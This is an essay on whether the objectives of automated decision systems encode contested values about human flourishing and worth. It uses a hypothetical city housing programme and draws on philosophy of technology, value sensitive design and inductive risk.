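# Do the objectives of automated systems encode contested ideas of human flourishing and worth?

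## What is an optimisation objective, and what would it mean for one to encode a view of human worth?

An optimisation objective is the quantity that designers build a system to predict accurately, or to make as large or as small as possible. A delivery firm wants the shortest total route, and the makers of a spam filter want the fewest misfiled messages. Scores for people also rest on objectives that somebody has chosen. Courts consult estimates of who will be arrested again, child protection agencies rank incoming calls, employers sort applicants, transplant services order their waiting lists and online platforms arrange what each user sees.

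People disagree about whether that quantity encodes a view of human beings. Many philosophers, sociologists and computer scientists argue that whoever picks it takes a side on what makes a life go well, what counts as harm or who deserves what. Others regard an objective as a neutral tool that its owner can use for any purpose. Some of them also think a written objective is better than officials' unwritten judgement, because outsiders can read and challenge it.

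Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, give the textbook form of an optimisation problem. It has variables, written x, that a decision-maker can set; constraints, which leave a set X of permitted solutions; and an objective function f(x), which assigns a number to every solution. The task is to find the x in X that makes f(x) largest or smallest. They imagine a company that gives its staff time slots at the water cooler to shorten the queue. The queue shrinks, but staff also lose conversations they used to have in it, and f has no term for that loss. The company can add terms for such effects. If f(x) is a cost, the new objective is f(x) + γE⁻(x) − δE⁺(x), where E⁻ and E⁺ are harms and benefits that the original calculation ignored, and the positive weights γ and δ, which mathematics does not determine, set how much each counts.

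### From a purpose to an action

Suppose a city has 100 places on a support programme, which offers a caseworker and help with rent for a year, and 1,000 people apply. The council wants to help those who need it most. Need is a construct, something one wants to know about but cannot observe directly. Analysts therefore pick a target variable, a recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, such as eviction within twelve months. Eviction is then a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the construct. The model gives each applicant a score, and officials act on scores above a threshold. People make choices at every stage, from defining the goal to setting the threshold.

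| Stage | In the city's programme | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Help those who need it most | Whether to aim at need, at likely benefit or at savings for the city |
| Construct | Need | Need for what: housing, health, income, company |
| Target variable | Eviction within 12 months | Eviction, emergency hospital visits or cost of services; one year or five |
| Score | Estimated probability of eviction | Which records to use, and which errors to treat as worse |
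| Threshold | The 100th highest score, say 0.62 | How many places to fund |
| Action | Offer of a place | Whether staff may depart from the ranking, and what the other 900 get |

Who ranks highest depends heavily on the target variable. A pensioner who owns her flat and cannot afford to heat it will score close to zero for eviction risk, however badly off she is. A young tenant in arrears may score high even though his parents would take him in. If the city predicts emergency hospital visits instead, their order may well reverse. The threshold is set by the number of places, and somebody decided to fund 100 and not 150. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, count that number among the political decisions that belong to the people with a stake in the system and not to its technicians.

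Some of the choices are technical, meaning that the purpose already settles them. Suppose the city's records include 200 past tenants with long-standing arrears. Of the 100 who had a caseworker, 10 per cent lost their homes. Of the other 100, who were otherwise alike, 50 per cent did. The recorded rate for the whole group is therefore 30 per cent. In a second group, none of whom had a caseworker, 35 per cent lost their homes. A model trained on the raw records will rank the second group above the first, although the first is at greater risk without caseworkers.

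Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, distinguish E[Y | X], the expected recorded outcome for people with features X, from E[Y(0) | X], their expected outcome without the intervention. Analysts can estimate the second by training only on people who did not receive the intervention. This works if people with the same features who did and did not receive it do not differ in other ways that affect the outcome, and if some people with each set of features did not receive it. A city that uses the first quantity when it wants the second has made a mistake rather than expressed a value.

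Sometimes a language model makes the choice. Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and employment. Without guidance, the newer models handled the distinction correctly in 78 per cent of the employment responses, 23 per cent of the child-welfare ones and 2 per cent of the healthcare ones. Full instructions on the target, the assumption and the method raised the rate to 99 per cent or more. Zhang and Coston also cite an Anthropic study in which researchers randomly assigned a language model an outcome measure to favour, and 92 per cent of expert analysts adopted the measure it favoured.

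What is known about how these choices are made in offices comes mainly from fieldwork. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months that one of the two researchers spent inside an American company in 2017. One of the company's subsidiaries sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. A manager asked for higher-"quality" leads. The team took quality to mean that a dealer would finance the person, and looked for data on dealers' past decisions. Few dealers shared it, so the team used credit scores instead, with 500 as the cut-off. Near the cut-off the model did little better than chance, and the company halted the project.

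Each version would have treated borrowers differently. Matching people to dealers' past decisions gives nearly everyone some chance of a loan but repeats whatever bias the dealers had. The cut-off shuts out everyone below 500, yet it might lead dealers to consider people they used to pass over. Passi and Barocas do not think it is obvious which is worse. Their informants never debated this question, and the decisions depended on cost and available data.

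In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) report much the same from fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare. They wanted a target variable to measure the right thing, but also to be simple, portable and easy to predict, and to require few resources. If a target failed on one of these criteria, they would replace it with a different target.

### What weights do

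Suppose now that the council wants to keep people in their homes and to get people into work. The model gives each applicant two numbers out of 100, and the council combines them as w × (risk of eviction) + (1 − w) × (chance of finding work with the programme's help).

| Applicant | Risk of eviction | Chance of work | Total if w = 0.7 | Total if w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 | 30 | 65 | 50 |
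| Ben | 50 | 70 | 56 | 62 |

Ana comes first under one weighting and Ben under the other, though nothing about either of them has changed. The order flips at w = 4/7 (about 0.57). The weight sets an exchange rate between the two goals. At w = 0.7 the council treats one point of eviction risk as worth about 2.3 points of employment chance, and at w = 0.4 as worth two thirds of a point. A council that ignores employment altogether has still chosen a weight, w = 1. But an applicant with 85 and 75 beats both Ana and Ben whatever w is, because the weight affects the order of two applicants only when each scores higher than the other on one of the goals.

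According to De Unánue and Sobrino, the objectives of automated systems in public institutions nearly always encode contested ideas of human flourishing and worth, because resources are short and the institution has to serve several values at once.

The council may give weight to employment because it believes that work is part of a good life, because it believes that people who will make good use of the help deserve it more, or simply because it wants to spend less on benefits. The formula is identical in all three cases, so it is risky to infer a philosophy from a formula.

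### Flourishing

A person flourishes when their life goes well for them. Philosophers more often call this well-being, and *Well-Being* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts theories of it into three families.

Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. A city of hedonists would ask participants how they felt, and for how long. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would give its user any experience, for life, without the experienced events really happening. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels. Hedonists can reply that people get more pleasure when they do not pursue it directly, so hedonism would lead us to expect a habit of valuing real achievements.

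On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Economists adopted this view partly because pleasures are hard to observe and compare, whereas choices reveal preferences and money can measure them. But people can want odd things, or too little. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician, fully informed of her options, who wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. In another standard example, an orphan raised by monks chooses to stay in the monastery because he has no idea what life as a cook or gardener would be like. The orphan's case is more troubling for a support programme, because applicants who have never had much may ask for little.

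Objective list theories count some things, such as knowledge or friendship, as good for a person for reasons other than pleasure or satisfied desire. Critics call this élitist. One answer is to put autonomy on the list; another is to say that the listed goods benefit only people who enjoy or want them. The encyclopedia also notes that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, which writers on algorithms often overlook. For example, an official may have firm views about the good life and still think that promoting them is not the city's job.

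The capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen founded and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, assesses well-being by what people are actually able to do and be. As *The Capability Approach* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people differ in their ability to turn the same resources into real opportunities. A rent subsidy, for example, does less for a wheelchair user in a town without lifts than for someone who can climb stairs. Recorded outcomes are a poor measure of capability, because a record that someone has no job does not distinguish a person whom nobody will hire from one who has chosen to stay at home with a child. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, Nussbaum derives a list of central capabilities from human dignity and wants constitutions to guarantee them to everyone up to a threshold. Adopting a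 threshold changes how an objective weighs gains to different people, as well as what it measures. A city that maximises a total score will prefer a gain of 20 points for someone comfortable to a gain of 15 for someone destitute, whereas a city that wants as few people as possible below a minimum may prefer the reverse.

### Moral worth and merit

Flourishing concerns how well a person's life goes, while worth concerns how much the person counts. "Worth" can mean either moral worth or merit. Moral worth is the standing that people commonly think everyone has equally, whatever they achieve. Merit consists of the qualities or performance for which some people rank above others.

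Immanuel Kant gave the classic account of the first. Thomas Hobbes had written that a man's worth is his price, meaning what others would give for the use of his powers. Kant granted that human beings have such a price when seen as one kind of animal among others. But he held that as persons they have dignity, which no price can match and which does not vary with rank, accomplishment or virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) pairs this account with Stephen Darwall's distinction between two kinds of respect. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding what to do. Appraisal respect means thinking well of somebody, and it comes in degrees. Darwall confines appraisal respect to people's moral quality as agents, so an employer's ranking of typists falls outside it, though the ranking also comes in degrees.

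Equal moral worth also has critics. Some philosophers hold that only morally good people have a claim to this respect. Mordacci argues in *A Short History and Theory of Respect* that respect was at first a hierarchical notion and became egalitarian mainly with the Enlightenment and Kant.

Given this distinction, scoring people does not in itself rank their worth. A city that ranks 1,000 applicants and turns down 900 does not thereby judge that the 900 matter less, just as a school does not deny a pupil's dignity by giving her a low mark. The city would come closer to Hobbes's view of worth if it scored applicants by the taxes they will pay minus the cost of the services they will use, and helped only those with a positive score. Even then, a Kantian would need to know more, because Kant allowed treating people as useful as long as they are not treated only that way.

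### Contested concepts

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, described concepts whose proper use involves endless dispute about what their proper use is. This is the sense of "contested" that matters here, and it requires more than disagreement. Gallie's example is an imaginary sport similar to skittles. The team that plays best is champion, but there are no judges or points. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and others for height, swerve or spin, though every team needs a little of each quality and all of them took their style from the same admired model. Supporters weight the qualities differently, each group can point to real evidence, and Gallie saw no general principle that could decide between them.

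From this he drew seven conditions. The concept must signify a valued achievement, the achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank those parts in different orders without absurdity. Changing circumstances must be able to alter what counts as achieving it, in ways nobody can predict. Each party must know that others dispute its use of the concept and have some grasp of their criteria. All parties must acknowledge a common exemplar, and their rivalry must plausibly help to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved. These last two conditions distinguish real contests from confusions in which people use one word for two things.

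One of Gallie's own examples, social justice, applies directly to the city. He thought it had two rival descriptions. On one, arrangements are just when people of merit get their due. On the other, they are just when people co-operate to provide the necessities of a worthwhile life and share them among all who take part. A council arguing over Ana and Ben could easily have the same dispute. Publishing w = 0.7 introduces a scoring rule into a dispute that had none. The city may have good reason to do so, since it must fill its places by some date, but choosing a number does not settle which side was right.

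Flourishing fits the first four conditions well. Whether it meets the sixth is more doubtful, because it is hard to name an exemplar that both hedonists and their opponents acknowledge. Many target variables, such as whether a tenant left under a court order, involve no contested concept.

### Three claims of different strength

The statement that objectives encode values can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

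The weak claim is that choosing an objective requires a value judgement. Supporting it requires showing that several objectives fit the stated purpose and that neither the data nor statistical method determines which one to use. The car-loan project provides such evidence. If the council itself specifies "eviction within twelve months", its analysts may have no value judgement left to make, because the council has already made it. The claim has limits. De Unánue and Sobrino restrict their own theses to systems that inform decisions about people and institutions, and exclude scientific uses such as predicting protein structure.

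The middle claim is that the objective in use favours some values over others. This is a claim about effects, so testing it means comparing the objective with another the city could have used, keeping the applicants and the number of places fixed, and seeing who enters and leaves the hundred. If 97 names appear on both lists, the choice made little difference, even if it seems philosophically important. If 40 people lose a place under the city's objective and most of them are elderly owners in cold flats, the city has put security of tenure ahead of health, and those 40 have grounds for complaint.

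The strong claim is that the objective embodies a contested idea of flourishing or worth. To support it, one has to name the idea, show that reasonable people dispute it in something like Gallie's sense, and show that it explains the objective better than more mundane explanations do. A list of winners and losers is not enough. Useful evidence would include design documents, records of officials rejecting a workable alternative on principle, or records of staff treating a high score as what it means to be deserving. The interviews by Guerdan and colleagues are evidence against the strong claim, since a target that analysts adopted because predicting it was easy and took few resources need not express anybody's idea of the good life. A defender of the claim can answer that motives don't matter, because a city that gives its places, year after year, to whoever has the highest predicted earnings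 treats earnings as what makes a person worth helping, whatever its analysts intended. That answer works only if a device can carry a value that none of its makers held, and philosophers of technology disagree about whether it can.

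## Can a design carry values, or do values enter only when it is used?

The debate over whether a designed object can carry values is older than scoring systems. Philosophers first argued about bridges, farm machinery and guns.

The best-known case is the roughly two hundred overpasses above Long Island's parkways. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) describes many of them as extraordinarily low, with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. According to his biographer Robert Caro, the public builder Robert Moses specified that height so that twelve-foot buses could not use the parkways. Poor and black New Yorkers normally travelled by public transport, so the bridges helped to keep them away from Jones Beach, a park Moses had created. He also vetoed a railway extension to the park. Winner concluded that Moses had built a social inequality into the bridges that would outlast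 him.

The history of Moses's low bridges is disputed. The title of a 1999 article by Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper lists them among the "urban legends" of their field, and Bernward Joerges objected the same year that the parkways' rules already barred buses. If Joerges is right, the bridges had little effect on who reached the beach, whatever Moses intended.

Winner also describes how Cyrus McCormick II spent about $500,000 in the mid-1880s on pneumatic moulding machines for his Chicago reaper factory. The machines made worse castings than the old process, at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years. But he had bought them to get rid of the skilled men who had organised a union, and by then he had succeeded.

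The mechanical tomato harvester resembles the city's scoring system more closely, because nobody seems to have meant any harm by it. Researchers at the University of California developed it from the late 1940s. It saved growers about five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, which suited only very large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, though output rose, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Plant breeders developed tomatoes tough enough to survive the machine, but they were less tasty. Two scholars who studied the controversy concluded that the developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner still says the harvester embodies a social order that rewards some people and punishes others. In optimisation terms, the objective included cost per ton but left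 out small farms, jobs and flavour.

Winner also discusses a stronger claim, that some technologies require a particular form of authority however their makers design them. His plainest example is the atom bomb, which even a democracy has to keep under a rigid chain of command. Other technologies suit one form of politics without requiring it. Advocates of solar power, for example, say it suits local self-government. Scoring systems probably belong in this second group. A ranking suits an office that wants to apply one rule to everybody, but the office could instead give the scores to its caseworkers as advice.

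### From bridges to software

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum applied this question to computer systems in a 1996 paper on bias. They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain individuals or groups, and they identified three sources of bias. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the designers. Technical bias comes from the limits of the machine, or from the way designers turn a problem into something a machine can handle. Emergent bias appears only after release, when the users or circumstances differ from those the designers had in mind.

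Brey (2009) repeats some of their examples in *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics*. Loan software that marks down applicants with ethnic surnames repeats a prejudice that existed before the software. A database that matches donor organs to patients may favour those who appear on the first screen, even though nobody is prejudiced in their favour. The city could meet all three kinds of bias. Its eviction records reflect which landlords go to court, its software may treat a missing rent record as rent paid, and a model trained when benefits covered most rents will be unreliable after benefits are cut.

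Brey also defines an embedded value, as a tendency to promote or harm some value across a thing's central uses. He is responding to what he calls the neutrality thesis, which holds that artefacts have no consequences of their own because people can use them in so many ways. A hammer can drive nails, flatten dough or kill someone. Brey grants that no consequence follows from every use of a thing, since even a car can serve as a barricade or a museum piece. But a petrol car's central uses, meaning the common and accepted ones that keep manufacturers making it, nearly all burn fuel, pollute the air and make noise. Spyware harms privacy in all its typical uses, so harm to privacy is embedded in it. Brey's definition does not mention what the spyware's developers wanted.

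He thinks such tendencies are strongest in things that act without much help from a user and in things with a fixed setting. An overpass 180 centimetres high keeps out tall vehicles. If it crosses the main road to an island, in a region where most white people drive and most black people take the bus, it keeps out one racial group. The same reasoning separates a model from the system around it. An eviction model on an analyst's laptop is much like the hammer, since the city could use its scores to offer help and a landlord could use them to turn people away. Once the city writes the model into a rule that sends offers of help to the top 100 applicants every year, it is more like the overpass.

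The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes hold that an artefact embodies a value only if people designed it for that value, if using it properly serves the value, and if it does so because of the design. By this test, a sea dike embodies safety. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing because nobody designed it for that. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, because it fails to help. Van de Poel has since extended the test to AI, distinguishing between the values designers intend, the values a system embodies, and the values people realise when they use it.

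Van de Poel and Brey disagree about unintended harms. Van de Poel considers a recommender system whose designers want to serve customers, but which repeatedly puts them in echo chambers. By Brey's definition, the system embeds this harm. Van de Poel prefers to say that it fails to embody some positive value, and that designers who see the harm recur have a duty to redesign the system. He keeps the condition about intention because he fears that without it, every knife would embody murder. But Brey's definition already excludes that case because it covers only central uses, the ones that keep an artifact in production, and murder is not one of these for a bread knife. The condition about intention is more useful for deciding whom to blame.

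Brey's definition is therefore the one that helps a critic of the city that ranks people by predicted earnings, whose staff never meant to honour earnings. It supports the middle claim, that the objective favours high earners, but not the strong claim, that the objective expresses the view that they are worth more. Brey mentions another conception, in which artefacts express values through their symbolic meaning, but sets it aside to concentrate on causes. A defender of the strong claim seems to need something like that conception, along with an account of how a ranking comes to mean anything to the people who see it.

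### The case for neutrality

Most philosophers of technology reject the view that technology is value-neutral. Heyndels finds few explicit defences of it and names Joseph Pitt as the clear exception. In *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*, Pitt (2014) argues that only people have values, because having a value means endorsing some state of affairs and being moved to act on it, which a bridge cannot do. He asks where in the overpass Moses's prejudice is supposed to be. An inspector could measure the clearance, test the concrete and read the plans without finding it.

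One can tell the whole Long Island story without attributing values to objects: Moses wanted to keep certain people out, so he ordered bridges too low for buses. It is not obvious what we learn by adding that the bridges embody racism, which may be only a figure of speech. Saying so can also do harm if it shifts the blame from Moses to the bridges. Winner conceded that blaming hardware appears even more foolish than blaming victims. With large systems, there is also no obvious way to decide whose values the result contains, because hundreds of people work on them from mixed motives. In 2011, Martin Peterson and Andreas Spahn defended a similar position, that artefacts are neutral tools with at most instrumental value, against philosophers who count artefacts as parts of moral agents.

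Pitt is right that a scoring rule does not value anything, and his opponents can agree. Brey, for example, says that computer systems do not act morally and bear no moral responsibility. He claims that a design can have a tendency, and nobody expects to find a tendency by looking inside a structure's concrete, just as nobody expects to find the danger of a sharp bend in the tarmac.

Brey's claim also implies that if the city replaced its entire housing office with people who knew nothing of the programme's origins, but kept the rule and the 100 places, much the same kinds of applicant would go on winning. If the new staff instead ended up helping quite different people under the same rule, the values would have been in the old staff. The answer affects whether a reformer should change the objective or deal with officials who ignore the ranking. Much of the rest of the dispute is about what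 the word "value" means.

Ratti and Russo, in *Science and Values*, draw a related distinction between the values that lead someone to choose a scientific concept or method and the values that it then promotes. The two can even clash. They say "promote" rather than "cause" because other things also affect whether anyone comes to endorse the value. An analyst could choose eviction as a target out of concern for tenants and still produce a programme that neglects elderly homeowners.

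### Value sensitive design

If designs can favour some values over others, designers can try to decide which. Friedman and her colleagues at the University of Washington developed value sensitive design for this purpose. The standard account, *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning, 2006), takes a position between Winner's and Pitt's. It holds that a technology's features make some values easier to support and others harder, much as a screwdriver turns screws well, works passably as a poker and is useless as a pillow. What happens also depends on what users are trying to do.

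The method combines three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat as they learn more. In the conceptual investigation, they establish whom the system affects, which values are at stake and what those values mean. Direct stakeholders interact with the system or its output, and indirect stakeholders are everyone else it affects. In the city, caseworkers who read the scores are direct stakeholders, while an applicant who never sees her score is an indirect one, although she has far more to lose. Friedman and colleagues introduced the category because designers tend to forget such people. Designers of medical record systems, for instance, have often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but given too little thought to patients' privacy. Because almost anyone can count as an indirect stakeholder, Friedman and colleagues advise giving priority to people the system affects strongly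 and to large groups it affects somewhat.

An empirical investigation uses interviews, surveys, observation or experiments to find out what these people think and do. In one project, researchers installed a large screen in an office that showed a live view of the plaza outside, to test whether it benefited workers as much as a window. Among people who looked for at least half a minute, those with the real window recovered better from mild stress. The team noticed early that passers-by were now on camera without knowing it, so it surveyed 750 of them and interviewed another 30. More women than men were worried about their privacy, which the researchers could not have learned from the office workers.

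Technical investigations concern the mechanism itself, whether it already exists or the team builds it. Friedman and others studied how web browsers from 1995 to 1999 handled cookies, the small files that sites store on a user's computer. They had already defined the value they were studying, informed consent, by five requirements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. In 1999 the browsers still accepted every cookie by default, without notifying new users. The team altered the Mozilla browser so that each cookie appeared in a sidebar as it arrived. While testing the changes, they saw that people who face constant requests for consent stop reading them, so they added a sixth requirement, minimal distraction, to their definition.

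Paul Waddell, Alan Borning and their colleagues tested the method on a harder case, UrbanSim, a program that simulates how a region's housing, jobs and traffic would develop under different policies over twenty years or more. By 2006 it had been applied to the regions around Eugene and Springfield in Oregon, Honolulu, Salt Lake City and Houston. Waddell later founded a company to supply the software to planners.

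People who quarrel over a new railway or a limit on building want different things. Some want walkable streets or open land, others cheap housing, short commutes, room for business or as little government as possible. The designers built three values into the program. It should be fair, favouring no group or mode of transport; it should be accountable, so that people could check how it worked; and it should support democratic decisions. They treated all other values as stakeholder values, which they would help people to express but did not rank.

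Instead of a total score, UrbanSim therefore gives its users many indicators, such as the acres of rural land converted to urban use each year, the degree to which poor households live apart from others, and the shares of travel by car and public transport. Users pick those relevant to what they care about. Providing these indicators also affected the underlying model. The programmers needed a finer map to simulate walking than to simulate driving, and without it residents who wanted walkable streets would have had no figures to bring to the meeting. To check the forecasts, the team ran the model for Eugene and Springfield from 1980 data and compared the simulated pattern of jobs in 1994 with the real one. The correlation was 0.917 when they allowed for misplacement by one cell of a 150-metre grid.

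UrbanSim avoids ranking values because it has no single quantity to maximise, but a council still ranks them when it votes for or against the railway. The indicators also slightly favour some values over others. Acres are easier to count than property rights, so a resident who cares about property rights has fewer indicators to cite in the debate. The designers say that the system is certainly not neutral about democracy. A city with 100 places and 1,000 applicants cannot use their solution, because it has to put the applicants in order.

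Philosophers have long complained that the method gives no help here. Friedman and colleagues define a value as what a person or group considers important in life, and accept that no "ought" follows from an "is". Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that designers who follow the method risk treating whatever stakeholders happen to value as morally right, and that they need an ethical theory to decide which values should prevail. Naomi Jacobs and Alina Huldtgren made a similar case in 2018. If the city's interviews showed that most residents would help families before single men, the council would still need some other basis for deciding whether to act on that preference.

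Friedman and colleagues do make moral commitments. They list thirteen values with ethical import, including welfare, privacy, autonomy and freedom from bias, many of them rooted in Kantian and consequentialist ethics. The UrbanSim team also committed itself to three values without waiting for every stakeholder to share them. But the list of thirteen is not ranked. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat a conflict between values as a constraint on the design rather than a choice between two options, because a better design may serve both sides. The browser project supports this advice, but the advice helps less if only one place is left for Ana and Ben, the two applicants in the city's example.

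A third reply is that philosophers do not agree on an ethical theory either, so a designer who built one in would be imposing it on everyone else. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) seek a middle course, arguing that AI calls for a somewhat modified version of the method. Designers would start from a set of published ethical principles, separate the values a system must respect from those it should promote, and keep monitoring the system after release. Monitoring is meant to address van de Poel's worry that a system that keeps learning may "disembody" the values its designers gave it. Ranking the values to be respected above those to be promoted would settle some conflicts, but not one between two applicants whom the city equally wants to help. In that case, the critics are right that the method leaves the choice to somebody's judgement.

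### Inductive risk

Another argument, published by the philosopher Richard Rudner in 1953, locates values in the step from evidence to conclusion, where they would arise even if everyone agreed on a design's goals. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* adapts Rudner's example of a factory, which should want more evidence that its buckles are sound if they are for seat belts than if they are for trouser belts. Philosophers use the term inductive risk for the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one, and the harm that follows from each.

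A little decision theory makes the point exact. Suppose that the city also sends housing officers to visit tenants, with no limit on the number of visits, and that a visit always prevents an eviction. A tenant has probability p of losing her home if nobody comes. A visit to someone who would have been fine is a false alarm, with cost C_FP, which covers the officer's time and an unwelcome knock on the door. If nobody visits and she loses her home, that is a miss, with cost C_FN. Count correct decisions as costing nothing. The expected cost of visiting is then (1 − p) × C_FP, and the expected cost of staying away is p × C_FN. The city should visit when the first is smaller:

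(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN)

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 4 times as bad, it is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, and if a miss is 9 times as bad, it is 0.1.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 tenants, 100 have a probability of 0.7, 200 have 0.3, 300 have 0.15 and 400 have 0.05. The table shows the expected results, with the loss from one false alarm as the unit.

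| Threshold | Visits | False alarms | Misses | Cost if a miss counts 1 | Cost if it counts 4 | Cost if it counts 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 30 | 125 | 155 | 530 | 1,155 |
| 0.2 | 300 | 170 | 65 | 235 | 430 | 755 |
| 0.1 | 600 | 425 | 20 | 445 | 505 | 605 |

Each of the three thresholds gives the lowest weighted total of errors under the ratio used to derive it. The city can estimate the probabilities from the eviction records, but it cannot determine from them which of the last three columns to use. The calculation also assumes that every miss is equally bad. If a council thinks losing a home is worse for a family with small children than for a single adult, it would need a separate threshold for each.

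Run backwards, the formula implies that with a threshold t, a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. But the support programme's cut-off of 0.62 may not reflect the council's values, because it was set by the number of places. It would imply that failing someone who needs a place is only about 0.6 times as bad as wasting a place, which the council need not believe. If the council thinks a miss is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, then with enough money it would also help the applicants between 0.2 and 0.62.

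Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses and can instead report probabilities and leave the decision to others. The derivation supports him up to a point, because p and the two costs are separate terms, so an analyst can estimate p without an opinion about the costs. Gregor Betz has defended the same division of labour more recently. He argues that scientists can avoid value-laden decisions if they state their uncertainty openly and word their findings carefully.

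Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, and she could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey's defenders answer that reporting a degree of confidence does not mean accepting anything. Others object that real scientists do not have exact probabilities in mind. Johnson notes that this objection may be weaker for computers, which could come closer to the ideal reasoner that Jeffrey's reply needs, but she leaves the question open.

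From 2000 onwards, Heather Douglas gave a better answer to Jeffrey. Before researchers have a probability to report, they have chosen a method, classified the evidence and interpreted it, and they can err in either direction at each step. In one of her examples, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers from a dioxin study and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours makes a false alarm about the chemical more likely but a missed danger less likely. The city's analysts face a similar choice about tenants who leave after a landlord's warning but before any hearing. Counting them as evicted raises the probabilities, perhaps more for tenants who are frightened of courts. The council sees only the final probability, so it cannot correct for this choice with a threshold.

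A follower of Jeffrey could ask the analysts to report both versions, which is good advice when only one choice is in doubt. But ten independent choices with two options each produce 1,024 versions, and someone has to decide which of them the council will see.

Douglas adds that experts should consider how others will use what they say. A bare probability carries authority, and Johnson cites studies in which algorithmic risk scores swayed judges. Ratti and Russo report that Justin Biddle and Quill Kukla have since widened the argument. They use "epistemic risk" for any risk of error in the practices by which people gain knowledge, and treat inductive risk in Rudner's sense as one kind. They class misclassifying a slide as an epistemic risk but not an inductive one, though somebody still has to manage it in light of values.

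### Inductive risk in machine learning

Biddle later applied this to the prediction of reoffending, arguing that developers make trade-offs that reflect values throughout the design of a system. Johnson argues for a similar conclusion in general terms. A program that detects human shapes could be good enough to switch on the lights in an office if it were right 75 per cent of the time, but in a self-driving car it should be nearly perfect. In her view, developers cannot simply aim at accuracy, because they have to decide how much is enough, and to do that they need to know how the errors will affect people.

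A judgement about how bad each error is can also enter through the loss function, the total penalty for wrong predictions that training minimises. With the usual logarithmic loss, the best score a model can give a tenant is her actual probability of eviction, p. If developers count every evicted tenant in the records 4 times, to penalise misses more heavily, the best score becomes 4p/(4p + 1 − p). A tenant whose probability is 0.2 now scores 0.5. A cut-off of 0.5 on this model selects the same people as a cut-off of 0.2 on the unweighted one, and an official who sees 0.5 could easily suppose that the system treats the two errors alike. The value judgement is now part of the objective, which Jeffrey's division of labour was meant to prevent.

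Johnson concedes that a purely probabilistic program might escape the argument from inductive risk, but she thinks this matters little because most programs go on to classify and act. That is true of a spam filter but less clearly true of the many public systems that only advise an official. Choosing the threshold is still a value judgement in those cases, but the official or the agency makes it.

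Her second argument comes from the philosopher Helen Longino. Researchers often choose between models on grounds that look purely scientific, such as simplicity, but what such a preference means in practice depends on the society in which they apply it. Her example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with one recommended dose for both sexes. Some twenty years later, researchers found that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should. Many still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to affect their driving. Johnson blames a preference for simplicity, with the male body taken as the standard. The example is not ideal, because a model that included sex would also have been more accurate, so a researcher who cared only about accuracy would have had reason to prefer it. Her argument is more persuasive when two models are equally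 accurate overall but make their mistakes about different people.

Inductive risk is enough to establish the weak claim for any system that acts on uncertain predictions, because the data do not determine how bad each error is. The choice of threshold makes little difference if nearly every tenant has a probability close to 0 or 1, since any threshold between 0.1 and 0.5 would send officers to almost the same homes. In the example above, however, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 sends officers to 200 more tenants, which prevents 60 evictions but means 140 people get visits they did not need. That supports the middle claim, since the lower threshold prioritizes keeping people in their homes over leaving them alone.

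The strong claim needs different evidence, because motives can't be inferred from a threshold or a weight. A council that counts each miss four times may be concerned about the misery of homelessness or the cost of emergency accommodation.

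## What do critics say is lost when public decisions are made by numbers?

Without a formula, the city's housing officers would have to read 1,000 files and choose 100 people using their own judgement. Historians and sociologists of quantification study what happens when a calculation replaces that judgement. Many think the public loses something even if the calculation is careful and nobody involved is prejudiced.

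### Rules for officials whom nobody trusts

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) that officials turn to numbers when they face distrust. Members of a close-knit group can rely on each other's skill and unwritten knowledge, but someone who has to convince strangers needs a result they can check. Porter therefore calls quantification a "technology of distance". His contrasting example is high-energy physicists, who know one another well enough to depend more on personal assessments than on formal procedure, according to *In Numbers We Trust*, the Issues in Science and Technology review of his 1995 book *Trust in Numbers*.

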